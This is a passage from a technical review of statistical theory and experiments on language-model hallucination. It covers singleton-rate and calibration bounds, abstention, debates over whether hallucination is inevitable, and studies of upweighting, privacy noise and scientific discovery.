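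Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, argue that a system built to answer questions shouldn't produce answers in proportion to their probability. In their example, a biased coin lands heads 70% of the time, and saying "heads" every time, with 70% confidence, predicts the most tosses correctly. A model that said "heads" only 70% of the time would be right in 58% of cases (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Wagner and Abend criticise Kalai and Vempala for assuming that calibration is appropriate when a model generates text.

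This objection is about what a chatbot should aim for and does not refute the proof. Kalai and Vempala themselves distinguish between predicting text and generating it, and they write that their result "should not be taken to mean that hallucination is inevitable". Wagner and Abend want models to state probabilities in their answers, although they acknowledge that current models often do this badly.

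Kalai and Vempala reprint two charts from OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, which show good calibration before post-training and worse calibration afterwards. They regard this as consistent with their theory, in which reducing hallucinations worsens calibration. But the charts come from a multiple-choice test, as Kalai and Vempala note, so they show a loss of answer calibration. The theorem requires only a loss of generative calibration, and the abstaining model in the table shows that a model can lose generative calibration and still have accurate confidence.

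Hu and colleagues conclude that developers should "stop destroying" the calibration base models already have. This is good advice if it means preserving the match between confidence and correctness. If developers also preserved the base model's tendency to produce each kind of statement as often as it appears in the source, they would preserve its hallucinations.

### Why giving up calibration isn't enough

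Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, used most of the bound's assumptions to prove that miscalibration does not always let a model avoid hallucination. They say that a model innovates if it gives any probability to statements outside its training data, and they call the total probability it gives them its innovation rate. Every hallucination is an innovation, because the training data contains only facts.

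Conversely, a model that can produce even one unseen statement can, with high probability, produce a falsehood. Let K be the largest possible number of facts and |U| the number of unseen statements. Any particular unseen statement is true with probability at most K/|U|, so the probability that the model can produce a falsehood is at least 1 − K/|U|.

Das and Srivastava also give a bound on the rate. With probability at least 1−δ,

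hallucination rate ≥ innovation rate × (1 − K/(δ|U|))

If K/|U| is one in a million and δ is 0.01, the formula's bracketed factor is 0.9999, so almost all innovation is hallucination. Calibration doesn't appear in the formula and matters only because it affects how much a model innovates. With a missing mass of 0.2, a calibrated model has to put about 20% of its output on unseen statements. Models that put 5% and 35% there can both have a miscalibration of 0.15, but the second hallucinates far more than the calibrated model. To reduce hallucinations, a developer has to move probability from unseen statements to seen facts or abstention.

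A model can be changed to hallucinate rarely without predicting text much worse. Kalai and Vempala describe a model that writes only the word "yay" 99% of the time, and otherwise writes as it did before. Its hallucination rate is below 1%, but its prediction loss (a measure of how badly it predicts text) rises by at most log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, per document, which is a small part of the total loss for a long document. Low prediction loss therefore doesn't by itself imply frequent hallucination, which is one reason the theorem is about calibration.

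The innovation bound also needs only a weaker form of regularity, in which unseen statements must be equally likely to be true but the source may mention some more often than others. Under this assumption, the sparsity term in Kalai and Vempala's bound grows in proportion to n. In the example with 100 million documents, it would be 30,000, which makes the bound useless. The innovation bound has no such term, so a large training set doesn't weaken it.

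However, Das and Srivastava's bound on innovation becomes much weaker when they relate it back to the missing mass, because they divide the missing mass by K+1. With a million facts and a missing mass of 0.2, the bound guarantees only that a calibrated model's innovation rate is at least about two in ten million. The figure of 0.199 therefore depends on the stronger assumption that unseen statements are equally common on average. Without that assumption, hallucination is still almost certain in principle, but the guaranteed rate is negligible.

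Das and Srivastava tested the link between innovation and hallucination on small models that predict each word from the few before it. They trained these models on 2,350 short customer reviews. A human judge and four language models decided whether each new text could be a review, and the share that failed closely tracked the innovation rate. This is weak evidence about plausible falsehoods, because the judges assessed whether a text resembled a review, not whether it was true. In another test, with made-up biographical records from *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), the innovation and hallucination rates were identical, as one would expect of records whose details follow no pattern.

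Outside such data, a new statement may well be true. If a model's training text includes a report that a woman ate at a certain restaurant last Tuesday, the model can infer that she has eaten there at some point, even if this appears in no document. It can also work out a sum that nobody has written down, and some scientific discoveries follow from known results. Regularity excludes these cases because the training data helps identify the true statements. Das and Srivastava suggest that if someone can check a model's statements and adjust the model based on the results, it may hallucinate less while still producing new statements.

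## The bound with questions and "I don't know" answers

Kalai and Vempala's theorem covers a model that is trained on text without abstentions and writes statements without a prompt. Kalai and colleagues extended it to questions and "I don't know" answers in their 2025 preprint, which *Nature* published in revised form in April 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. Their proof compares writing valid text with the easier task of recognising it.

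### Using a model as a classifier

The proof divides all plausible texts into valid texts, V, and errors, E. For hallucinations, E contains every text with at least one plausible falsehood. In an "is-it-valid" test, a classifier has to accept valid texts and reject errors. Half of the test items are valid texts from the training source, and half are errors picked uniformly at random from E.

Any language model can serve as a classifier, because it assigns a probability to every text. The rule is to accept a text if its probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and otherwise to reject it. If the source never produces errors, then for any model

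error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is the probability that the model outputs an error. The last term, δ, is a form of generative miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model assigns to the accepted texts and the total the source assigns to them.

Suppose a source produces ten true statements equally often, and 1,000 false statements are possible. The training data contains eight of the true ones. A model gives each of these eight a probability of 0.1 and spreads the remaining 0.2 evenly over the other 1,002 statements. The threshold is 1/1,000, so the rule accepts the eight statements from the training data and rejects everything else, including the other two true statements. Each of these two makes up 5% of the test, so the misclassification rate is 0.1. The model and the source both give the accepted statements a total probability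 of 0.8, so δ is zero. The minimum error rate is therefore 2 × 0.1 − 10/1,000, or 0.19, and the model's actual error rate is just under 0.2.

The proof treats accepted and rejected texts separately. The model outputs each accepted error with probability above 1/|E|, but that error makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test. Accepted errors therefore add at least twice as much to the error rate as to the misclassification rate.

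The misclassified texts among those rejected are the valid ones. Valid texts make up half of the test, so the source's total probability for rejected texts is twice the share of the test made up of rejected valid texts. The model's total for rejected texts differs from the source's by δ. Valid texts account for at most |V|/|E| of the model's total, because there are at most |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest belongs to errors. Adding the two parts gives the theorem.

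A low bound doesn't imply a low error rate. If the model in the example put its remaining 0.2 on just two false statements, its error rate would be 0.2, but δ would also be 0.2 and the bound would fall below zero.

The theorem also applies to errors about things that follow a pattern, if the model is too simple to represent the pattern. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a trigram model that has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with "his mind". Both prompts end in "out of", and a trigram model predicts each word from only the previous two, so it must give "her" the same probability in both. If the prompts are equally common, it is wrong at least half the time. More training data wouldn't help, but a model that uses more of the preceding words could easily get both right.

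### Why pretraining keeps miscalibration small

The bound is useful only if δ is small. Pretraining minimises cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −ln(model's probability) over texts from the source. Let P be the model's total probability for the accepted texts and Q the source's, so that δ is |P − Q|. Now multiply the model's probability for every accepted text by a number s, and divide all the probabilities by 1 − P + sP so that they add up to 1 again. This changes the loss by

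ln(1 − P + sP) − Q ln s

At s = 1, the slope of this expression is P − Q. Unless δ is zero, a small change in s can reduce the loss, so training has not yet reached a minimum. For example, if P is 0.7 and Q is 0.8, setting s to about 1.71 raises P to 0.8 and reduces the loss by about 0.026.

This argument assumes the model is flexible enough to make roughly this adjustment and that training finds it. It also applies only to training that minimises cross-entropy. Post-training often uses reinforcement learning, which rewards whole answers rather than a match to the source's probabilities, so δ may grow.

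A small δ is a weaker condition than the generative calibration in Kalai and Vempala's theorem. Their definition compares the model with the source in every group of equally probable statements, whereas δ compares them only on the total for all texts above one threshold. A model that is perfectly calibrated by their definition therefore has a δ of zero. δ is also much easier to measure, because a tester who knows the number of possible errors can compare the share of training texts above the threshold with the share of the model's outputs above it.

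### The singleton theorem for questions

With questions, each example consists of a prompt and a response. The prompts come from the same distribution in training and in use, and the model determines only the responses. For arbitrary facts, each prompt has one right answer, drawn uniformly at random from the possible answers and independently of the answers to other prompts. The source gives the right answer with some fixed probability for that prompt and otherwise responds "I don't know". Both responses count as valid.

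A singleton is now a prompt that the training data answers exactly once, ignoring abstentions. The singleton rate still divides by N, the total number of training examples, which includes abstentions. With probability at least 99%,

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/min|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

min|E| is the smallest number of wrong answers for any prompt, and the 2 stands for the two valid responses. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* derives the sampling term in the general form 6 ln(3N/γ)/√N, for a guarantee that holds with probability 1 − γ. At γ = 0.01, the constant part is 6 ln 300, or about 34.2, rounded up to 35 in the theorem.

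A birthday without the year has 364 wrong answers, so 2/min|E| is about 0.005. If the singleton rate is 0.2 and δ is zero, the minimum depends on N as follows:

| Training examples (N) | Sampling term | Minimum error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.903 | None |
| 1 million | 0.118 | 0.077 |
| 100 million | 0.015 | 0.180 |
| 10 billion | 0.002 | 0.193 |

With 10,000 examples, the formula gives −0.71, which rules out nothing. The result becomes positive only at about 330,000 examples.

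Kalai and Vempala's bound guaranteed nothing for birthdays without the year, however large the training set, because its sparsity term was 0.82. The new theorem avoids this problem by assuming that answers to different prompts are independent. Lucky guesses about some people then tend to offset unlucky guesses about others, so the proof can use Hoeffding's inequality, which is much tighter than Markov's for sums of many small independent quantities.

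The proof begins with the missing mass, here the probability that the next example answers a prompt that the training data never answered. The singleton rate again estimates it. The training data contains no information about the right answers to these prompts, so the proof can treat those answers as if they were picked at random after training. Suppose the classifier accepts 30 of the 365 possible dates for some unseen person. It then wrongly rejects the right date with probability 335/365, and on average it wrongly accepts 30/365 of the wrong dates. These two rates add up to 1 however many dates it accepts. Right and wrong answers each make up half of the test, so the classifier misclassifies half of the items about unseen people on average. The overall misclassification rate is therefore at least about half the missing mass, and by the factor of 2 in the general theorem, the error rate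 is at least about the whole missing mass.

A perfectly calibrated version of Kalai and Vempala's memorising model comes close to this minimum. For prompts that the training data never answered, it abstains as often as the source does and otherwise picks an answer at random. With 100 million examples and a singleton rate of 0.2, its error rate is at most 0.201 with 99% probability, so no proof could raise the general minimum of 0.18 by much.

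### Why adding abstentions to the training data isn't enough

Adding "I don't know" responses to the training data can lower the share of a model's responses that are false without making the answers it does give more accurate. Suppose a developer adds one abstention for every answer, with the same mix of prompts. N doubles while the number of singletons stays the same, so the singleton rate falls from 0.2 to 0.1. A calibrated model now abstains half the time, and about 10% of its responses are false, which is still about 20% of the answers it gives.

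The added abstentions don't help because they are unrelated to what the model has learned. The source produces "I don't know" answers about a given person equally often whether or not that person's birthday is in the training data. A model that abstained exactly when its training data had no answer would make no errors in this setting. But like the abstaining model described earlier, it would be miscalibrated by about the missing mass, which would reduce the bound to zero.

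### Which questions the rate applies to

The singleton rate is a share of mentions, and the theorem assumes that questions name people as often as the training text does. A 20% singleton rate therefore doesn't imply that a fifth of all people, or a fifth of any list of people, will get a false birthday. Two summaries of the theorem can be read that way. United Nations University's *Why AI Keeps Making Up Facts* says that if 20% of birthday facts appear only once in training, an AI should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday questions. Kalai and colleagues themselves write that base models should hallucinate on at least 20% of "birthday facts".

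Suppose the training data contains 100 million mentions of birthdays, covering 40 million people, and 20 million of those people have only one mention. Half of the people are singletons, but the singleton rate is 0.2. Suppose also that the source could mention a billion people in all, and that a base model has memorised every birthday it has seen and guesses the rest. Its error rate depends on who asks what:

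- If questions name people as often as the source does, about 20% of the answers are false.
- If someone asks once about each of the billion people, about 96% are false, because the training data lacks 960 million of them.
- If users ask only about people in the training data, none are false.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that it is unrealistic to assume the same mix of prompts in training and in use, and suggest that error rates may be even higher when the assumption fails. They would be higher for a user who asks mostly about private individuals, but lower for one who asks mostly about celebrities.

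The figure also applies only to calibrated models, which are usually base models. The singleton rate alone therefore can't predict how often a finished chatbot will hallucinate, since the chatbot may have been trained to abstain during post-training and may be able to search the web.

### Is hallucination inevitable?

Kalai and colleagues reject the view that all language models must hallucinate. They describe a system with a question-and-answer database and a calculator. It can give the chemical symbol for gold and work out 3 + 8, and it says "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, so by their theorem it must have a large δ. In their blog post, they make the same point about chatbots, which can abstain when uncertain. They add that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no answer that a model could find.

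Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, concluded that no language model can be free of hallucination. They treat a model as a computer program that returns an answer to every question, and they count any difference from the one correct answer as a hallucination. Their proof uses a diagonal argument like Georg Cantor's. They list all the models in some class, at every stage of training, as h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on, and all possible questions as s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. They then define the correct answer to each question sᵢ as something that none of the models h₀ to hᵢ outputs. Model h₅ is therefore wrong about s₅ and every later question, and the same holds for every other model from its own place in the list, so each model hallucinates on infinitely many questions.

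Xu and colleagues choose the correct answers in their proof to contradict the models, so the proof shows that every model would fail in some imaginable world. It doesn't show how often a model fails in the real world, or that it gets anyone's birthday wrong. They limit their conclusion to models that are "general problem solvers" and have learned only from examples of questions and answers. They accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and that their theorem doesn't apply to models that can use outside knowledge, such as a search engine or a database. They therefore disagree with Kalai and colleagues less than the title suggests. The database system isn't a general problem solver, and it avoids errors only by declining nearly every question.

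Some of their examples involve real limits on computation. A list of every 40-letter string of As and Bs would have about a trillion entries, so no model that must answer quickly can write it out. But a model can say that the list is too long. Kalai and colleagues likewise treat "I don't know" as a valid response to a question that is too hard to compute.

Later papers still argue that hallucination is inevitable. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) repeats the diagonal argument and objects that a model that refuses to answer reveals its "incompleteness". Incompleteness is a real disadvantage, but refusing to answer isn't a false statement. *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) argues that no finite set of past data can guarantee correct answers in an unlimited future. This is a better objection to the database system, which might keep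 naming a head of government who has left office. To avoid such errors, the system would have to abstain on questions whose answers may have changed, or give the date when each answer was correct.

In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) accept the diagonal argument but deny that it explains the errors people see in practice. An infinite set of questions can have a very small total probability. Suppose users ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that fails on every question after the 20th fails on infinitely many questions, but users encounter a failure only about once in a million questions.

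Their proof uses a program that memorises its training examples and returns a blank for any other question. With enough error-free examples, its error rate falls below any chosen level, whatever the correct answers are. However, if nearly all questions had up to 20 characters from a 27-character alphabet, their formula would require more than 10³⁰ examples. Suzuki and colleagues don't claim that real models need this much data, because real language has patterns that their proof doesn't use.

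This result is compatible with the singleton theorem. The memorising program can fail only on questions missing from its training data, so its error rate is at most the missing mass. The missing mass shrinks towards zero as the data grows, but at any given size it may still be 0.2. Suzuki and colleagues also count a blank as a hallucination unless it happens to be an acceptable answer. If blanks counted as abstentions, the program would never hallucinate, even with very little data.

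However, a system that abstains answers fewer questions. Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, shows that this is unavoidable in parts of mathematics. In a formal theory of arithmetic with both addition and multiplication, some statements are provable, some are refutable, and some are neither. Imamura applies a classical result that no program that always finishes can answer "yes" to every provable statement and "no" to every refutable one, even if any answer, including "I don't know", is allowed for the rest. A program that always finishes and never gives a wrong answer must therefore abstain on some questions that the theory settles. A program that may run forever can search through all possible proofs and eventually answer every settled question, but it never stops on the others.

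The limit doesn't apply to simpler theories, such as arithmetic with only addition, where a program can in principle answer every question. It doesn't apply to birthdays either, because a finite table could hold all of them.

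## Experiments that change the share of one-off facts in training

The theorems link a calibrated model's falsehoods to the singleton rate of its training data. To test this link, researchers need data in which they can set the singleton rate and recognise every false statement. They can do neither with ordinary web text, so the experiments use data built or selected for the purpose.

### Film records and synthetic biographies

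*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, by Muqing Miao and Michael Kearns of the University of Pennsylvania, appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in February 2026. The first version of the paper used 20,000 records from the film database IMDb, each listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. Miao and Kearns gave each record a number of copies, drew 5,000 training examples at random, and fitted a bigram model, which predicts each item from only the one before it. The model then generated 5,000 records, and any that weren't among the original 20,000 counted as hallucinations.

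A bigram model makes errors by combining details from different films. After a director's name, it may generate the genre of any of that director's films in the training data, and after the genre, the year of any film in that genre. Each adjacent pair of details appears in the training data, but the complete record may not describe any film.

The number of copies of each film came from a Pareto distribution, a common model of very unequal quantities such as wealth. The singleton rate ranged from close to 0%, when a few films filled most of the training set, to about 80%, when the films had similar numbers of copies. Over this range, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0% to 45%. In the published version, it rose from about 0% to 50% as the singleton rate went from 0% to 100%. Bell-shaped distributions were less informative because they kept the singleton rate between 70%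 and 90% whatever their settings.

A slope of one half can be consistent with the bound, under which the hallucination rate is at least the singleton rate minus miscalibration and some small terms. With a singleton rate of 80% and a hallucination rate of 45%, the bound holds only if generative miscalibration is at least 0.35, or about 0.26 after allowing for sampling error at 99% confidence. Miao and Kearns could calculate miscalibration because they had set the source's probabilities themselves, and they found that it was low when the singleton rate was low and rose with it. If miscalibration is about half the singleton rate throughout, the minimum set by the bound also rises with a slope of one half.

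Miscalibration rises with the share of one-off facts because the model repeats its training examples too often. If all 20,000 films are equally common, about 78% of 5,000 random draws are singletons, meaning films drawn only once, and the films never drawn account for about 78% of the source's probability. A calibrated model would have to put about that share of its output on unseen statements, but a bigram model reproduces many of its 5,000 examples whole. When a few films fill the training set, unseen films have very little of the probability, so repeating examples causes less miscalibration.

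The slope therefore depends on the model. Miao and Kearns report that models that used more of the preceding items generally hallucinated less, other things being equal. Like the repeating model described earlier, a model that used all of them could only repeat complete training records and would never hallucinate.

In the first version of the paper, Miao and Kearns also tested Google's Gemini without further training. They put more than 1,000 invented statements into a prompt and examined the statements Gemini produced. Each invented statement combined made-up names with random numbers and strings, so Gemini had practically no chance of guessing a true statement it hadn't read. The hallucination rate rose as the singleton rate in the prompt rose from 10% to 90%. This suggests that the relationship isn't limited to bigram models, although reading a prompt is different from learning in pretraining.

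In the published version, Miao and Kearns also trained T5 and GPT-2, two older and fairly small families of language model, on data drawn from 10,000 synthetic biographies, again using Pareto sampling to set the singleton rate. They used these models mainly to test whether deliberate miscalibration could reduce hallucination.

### Repeating some of the examples

The bound permits a lower hallucination rate when miscalibration is higher. Miao and Kearns increase miscalibration by "upweighting", which means giving the model extra copies of some training examples. In the film experiment, they counted each chosen record one extra time. Miscalibration jumped when they upweighted the first 312 of the 5,000 records, and returned to its starting level when they had upweighted all of them, because doubling every count leaves the probabilities unchanged. In between, hallucination fell by up to half,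 with the largest reductions at high singleton rates.

For example, suppose two training records share a director and nothing else. The model starts with each film equally often and, after the director, picks either genre with probability 1/2, so half of the records it generates mix the two films. If the first record counts ten times, the model starts with that film 10/11 of the time and, after the director, picks that film's genre 10/11 of the time. Only about 17% of the records it generates then mix the films, but it reproduces the second record less than 1% of the time, down from 25%.

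With the biographies, the effect of repeating examples depended on the model and the timing. At a singleton rate of 27.65%, repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training cut hallucination by about 40% in T5-Small. Late repetition made the GPT-2 models worse, while early repetition reduced their hallucinations by 8–10%. The theorem can't explain this difference because it concerns only the finished model's probabilities, not the order of its training examples. A developer would have to find the right timing by experiment for each kind of model.

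The repetition also left the upweighted models less accurate than models trained without it, and it may make their output less varied by concentrating probability on the repeated examples. A lower hallucination rate therefore doesn't by itself show that a model has become more useful. In the film example, the model makes fewer mistakes partly because it hardly ever mentions the second film.

### What this means for removing duplicates

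Miao and Kearns suggest that developers should reconsider how aggressively they remove duplicates from training text, and perhaps bring some back during post-training. Their experiments support this only indirectly. They repeated examples from a collection in which every statement was true, and they did not compare a model trained on deduplicated web text with one trained on the original. On the web, advertisements and rumours may be repeated as much as facts. Miao and Kearns also acknowledge that removing duplicates discourages models from memorising passages and helps them generalise.

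The singleton rate is a poor guide to this choice, because adding or removing copies changes the measured rate but not the missing mass, as with the duplicated obituaries earlier. Miao and Kearns therefore treat the singleton rate as fixed while they upweight. The extra copies can affect hallucination only by changing the model.

Extra weight on facts can increase hallucination. Guo and Li trained a small network, with 15,145 parameters (adjustable numbers), to tell facts from non-facts. When they gave facts more weight in training, the network became more confident about facts but also assigned high confidence to more non-facts, causing "a sharp rise in hallucination". They recommend putting more emphasis on rejecting non-facts. This result doesn't contradict Miao and Kearns, who favoured some facts over others in models that write statements, whereas Guo and Li favoured all facts over non-facts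 in a model that classifies statements. But a chatbot has to both write and classify statements with limited memory, so it isn't clear which effect would dominate.

A direct test would be to train the same model on the same web text with different amounts of duplication, then compare its hallucinations and accuracy. The FineWeb2 pipeline would make this fairly easy to set up because it records how many near-copies it has removed.

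### Privacy noise

Upweighting moves probability towards statements in the training data, whereas differentially private training can move it away from them. This method is meant to prevent anyone from working out whether a particular example was in the training data. It limits how far each example can push the model's parameters and adds random noise to the combined push. Apart from a tiny allowance for failure, including an example can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, where ε is the privacy budget. Smaller values of ε are stricter, and at ε = 2 the factor is about 7.4.

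A strict privacy budget should stop a model from learning singletons, since each depends on a single example. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, found that the model tends to write false facts rather than leave out the ones it didn't learn. They trained GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, on 20,355 Wikipedia articles, including 124 on AI and 231 on science that were newer than the model's pretraining data. They gave the model the title of each article and asked it to write the text. Another language model split the result into claims and checked each against the original article.

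| GPT-J's training on the articles | Claims supported, AI | Claims supported, science |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| Without privacy noise | 37.7% | 56.1% |
| With noise, ε = 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| With noise, ε = 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |

On the AI articles, the noise removed most or all of the benefit of training. The differences from training without noise were statistically significant except at ε = 16 on the AI articles, but they were modest compared with the 44% to 62% of claims that had no support even without noise.

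Human readers found a larger gap. On AI articles where both models had scored at least 50%, they judged 54% of claims supported for the model without noise and 32% for the model with noise (ε = 16). The share they judged true fell less, from 51% to 43%. The two measures differ because Ramesh and colleagues count any claim that the training data doesn't support as a hallucination, even if it is true, so their figures can't be read directly as rates of falsehood.

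Privacy noise in pretraining seems to do more damage. Google pretrained VaultGemma, a model with 1 billion parameters, at ε = 2. On the science articles, 39.5% of its claims were supported, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3, a model of similar size trained without noise. On the AI articles, the figures were 43.2% and 51.9%. GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model, scored 39.1% on the science articles, even though they were written after it was trained. Noise may not account for the whole gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3, because their training data differed. Gemma 2 used the same data mixture as VaultGemma and scored 50.3% on science, but it has about twice as many parameters.

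Ramesh and colleagues studied the role of calibration by repeating Miao and Kearns's bigram experiment with invented statements about a person, a food and a place. Of 25,000 possible statements, 2,000 were true, and the model trained on a sample of 200. Upweighting reduced hallucination modestly and unevenly. When they added privacy noise to the model's counts, hallucination rose steadily with the amount of noise.

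Privacy noise does harm because it is also added to the counts of pairs that never occurred. Suppose the training data links a person to pasta three times and never to any of 24 other foods. Without noise, the model always picks pasta. Suppose random noise with an average size of 1 is then added to every count, and negative results are replaced with zero. The 24 absent foods get an average count of 0.5 each, or 12 in total, while pasta stays near 3, so the model picks pasta only about a fifth of the time. Upweighting and privacy noise can both make a model miscalibrated, but they affect hallucination in opposite ways, which is consistent with Das and Srivastava's bound on innovation.

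Ramesh and colleagues measured how widely GPT-J spread its probability over possible next tokens. They couldn't measure generative miscalibration because nobody knows the true probabilities behind Wikipedia. The private models needed more tokens to cover 90% of the probability, and the number grew as privacy became stricter. On articles from GPT-J's original pretraining data, the noise left the ranking of tokens largely intact and hallucination hardly changed, but on new articles the ranking shifted and hallucination increased. These results fit the explanation from the bigram model, but they don't prove that the wider spread caused the false claims.

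Ordinary measures of prediction can fail to reveal the problem. On many science topics, the private model at ε = 16 had a lower average prediction error than the model trained without noise, but its articles contained more unsupported claims. Repeating the lost facts in training may not restore them either. In a separate test with GPT-2 and made-up facts, Ramesh and colleagues found that the model learned none of the facts at ε = 13 or below, even after 900 repetitions.

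### When the missing mass holds discoveries

Kalai and Vempala's regularity assumption, that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, leaves almost no room for discoveries. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption for part of the missing mass. In science, known results make some untested claims much more plausible than others. A chemist can't be sure that a proposed compound exists, but can rule out most random combinations of elements.

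They divide unseen statements into a "frontier" of plausible claims and a much larger set of arbitrary ones. Given the training data, each frontier claim is true with a probability between α and β. Let γ be the average probability of truth among the frontier claims that a model produces, weighted by how often it produces them. A share γ of this output is then expected to be true and a share 1−γ false, so

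expected discoveries / expected frontier hallucinations = γ/(1−γ)

The model makes one discovery for every hallucination if γ is 0.5, and one for every nine if γ is 0.1. More cautious claims have a higher γ but add less to what is known. For a stranger's birthday, where every date is equally plausible, γ is 1/365 and the model makes one discovery for every 364 hallucinations, so the distinction between the two makes little difference for arbitrary facts.

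The exchange rate excludes hallucinations beyond the frontier. Let ρ be the share of the model's unseen output that consists of arbitrary statements. If γ is 0.5 and ρ is 0.4, only 30% of the unseen output is expected to be true, and nearly all the rest is false.

Uzunoglu and colleagues also derive a ceiling and a floor for the share of a model's output that consists of discoveries. Apart from sampling error and a sparsity term like Kalai and Vempala's,

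α(1−ρ) × (singleton rate − miscalibration) ≤ expected discoveries ≤ β × (singleton rate + miscalibration)

For a calibrated model with a singleton rate of 0.2, α = 0.1, β = 0.5 and ρ = 0.4, discoveries should make up between 1.2% and 10% of the output. Both limits depend on the singleton rate. The range is wide, and α and β are hard to estimate. The proof also assumes that the model never gives a frontier claim the same probability as a statement from its training data, or at least never puts the two in the same calibration group.

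Uzunoglu and colleagues tested the idea on two open models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and Google's Gemma 3 12B. In the materials task, a model had to give the exact formula of a material from a list of its chemical elements, the desired properties and an outline of the crystal structure without the atoms' identities. The training examples came from a November 2024 copy of the Materials Project database, and the test used formulas that first appeared in the September 2025 copy, after both models' knowledge cutoffs. The researchers built training sets with singleton rates from 0% to 100%, first with 10,000 examples and then with 4,000 that included written reasoning.

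With 16 attempts per material, gpt-oss-20b found 21.3% of the new formulas after training at a singleton rate of 0%, 22.5% at 50% and 27.8% at 100%. Without the crystal outline, it found fewer, but the gain between singleton rates of 0% and 100% was almost the same, from 13.9% to 20.6%. More reasoning at test time raised the success rate, but the trend remained.

In the genomics task, the model received a DNA sequence of 200 bases and a requested change in its activity in three types of human cell. The model had to name the single edit that had produced this change in a laboratory dataset. Success again rose with the singleton rate for both models, whether they had one attempt or 16.

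These are discoveries in a limited sense, because the answers already existed and the prompts contained substantial clues. But the test is strict in one way, because it would count a different material with the right properties as a failure.

In the materials task, a "singleton" is a combination of elements that appears in only one training example. In the genomics task, it is a sequence that shares no more than 150 bases with any other in the training set. Neither is the same as a fact that occurs once. The researchers also selected examples to reach each singleton rate, so the rate no longer estimates the missing mass of the database. For example, at a rate of 0%, the Good–Turing estimate would be zero, even though every material in the test was new.

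For unseen materials from the 2024 database, a higher singleton rate increased both discoveries and hallucinations, as the theory predicts. For the newer materials, 98–99% of the model's output was outside its training data at every singleton rate, so the additional discoveries replaced hallucinations. This is better than the theory predicts, but it means that a larger share of unseen output can't explain the main result.

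Greater variety in the training data might also explain the increase in discovery. To test this, Uzunoglu and colleagues kept the number of examples at 10,000 and the number of element combinations at 5,000, and raised the singleton rate from 0% to 40%. Discovery still increased. But raising the singleton rate also made the remaining combinations more frequent. At 0%, every combination appears twice, while at 40%, 4,000 appear once and the other 1,000 appear six times each. The test shows that the number of different combinations isn't the whole explanation, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the singletons.

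When gpt-oss-20b went through the second training set three or five times instead of once, discovery no longer rose with the singleton rate. The extra passes helped at low singleton rates, but a single pass gave the best results at high ones. Expected calibration error had stayed flat across singleton rates after one pass, but it increased with the singleton rate after several. (This error measures the calibration of answers, whereas the theorem uses generative calibration.) If upweighting has a similar effect, a developer who uses it to reduce hallucinations may also lose some discoveries. However, Uzunoglu and colleagues repeated the whole training set, not a selected part of it.

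### Counting singletons in real training text

All three groups controlled the training data in at least some of their experiments, which makes it easier to identify causes. But none measured the singleton rate of a frontier model's training text, and no such measurement appears to have been published. The theorem's minimum for a real model is therefore unknown, even for a single kind of fact such as birthdays.

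The closest attempts use open models. *LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) searched the training text of OLMo 2 for names from public databases and selected some that occur exactly once. This makes it possible to test the model on subjects named only once in that text. Counting names doesn't give a singleton rate for facts, because a person whose name appears fifty times may still have a birthday that appears once.

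Among 115 million hyperlinks in English Wikipedia, Gottesman and colleagues found about 993,000 entities with exactly one link pointing to them. If each hyperlink counts as an observation, the singleton rate for entities is about 0.9%. The rate for facts about them is probably much higher. Wikipedia concentrates on well-known subjects and usually links only the first mention in an article, so the 0.9% figure is weak evidence about the web as a whole.

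Counting facts directly requires a rule for recognising them. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) counts a fact from a known list each time its two entities occur in the same sentence. This rule would count "Einstein never returned to Ulm" as a statement of his birthplace and miss "he was born there". *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) counts a fixed list of facts in Dolma, an open and mostly English training collection. In languages that don't use the Latin alphabet, most of the facts occur very few times or not at all, so a single rate of one-off facts for a whole collection could hide large differences between languages. A fixed list can't provide that rate, because the collection also contains facts that aren't on the list.

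Researchers also can't avoid the problem by counting in a database instead. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025) compares how often entities appear in the training corpus Dolma and in Wikidata, a public database of facts. The correlation is only 0.29, so an entity that is rare in Wikidata may be common in training text, and vice versa.

A developer with access to the full training text could estimate the singleton rate, which is the share of mentions that have no match elsewhere, without counting every fact. The developer could pick 1,000 mentions of birthdays at random and search the text for other mentions of the same person's birthday. The standard error from sampling would be at most 1.6 percentage points. The search would be harder than the sampling, because any paraphrase it missed could make a repeated fact look like a singleton.

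## How many repetitions a model needs to learn a fact

A model can fail to recall a fact that its training text contains. The theorems about singletons don't cover such errors. Real models learn through many small adjustments to their parameters, and a single mention of a fact often changes them too little for the model to answer with it.

### What one mention does

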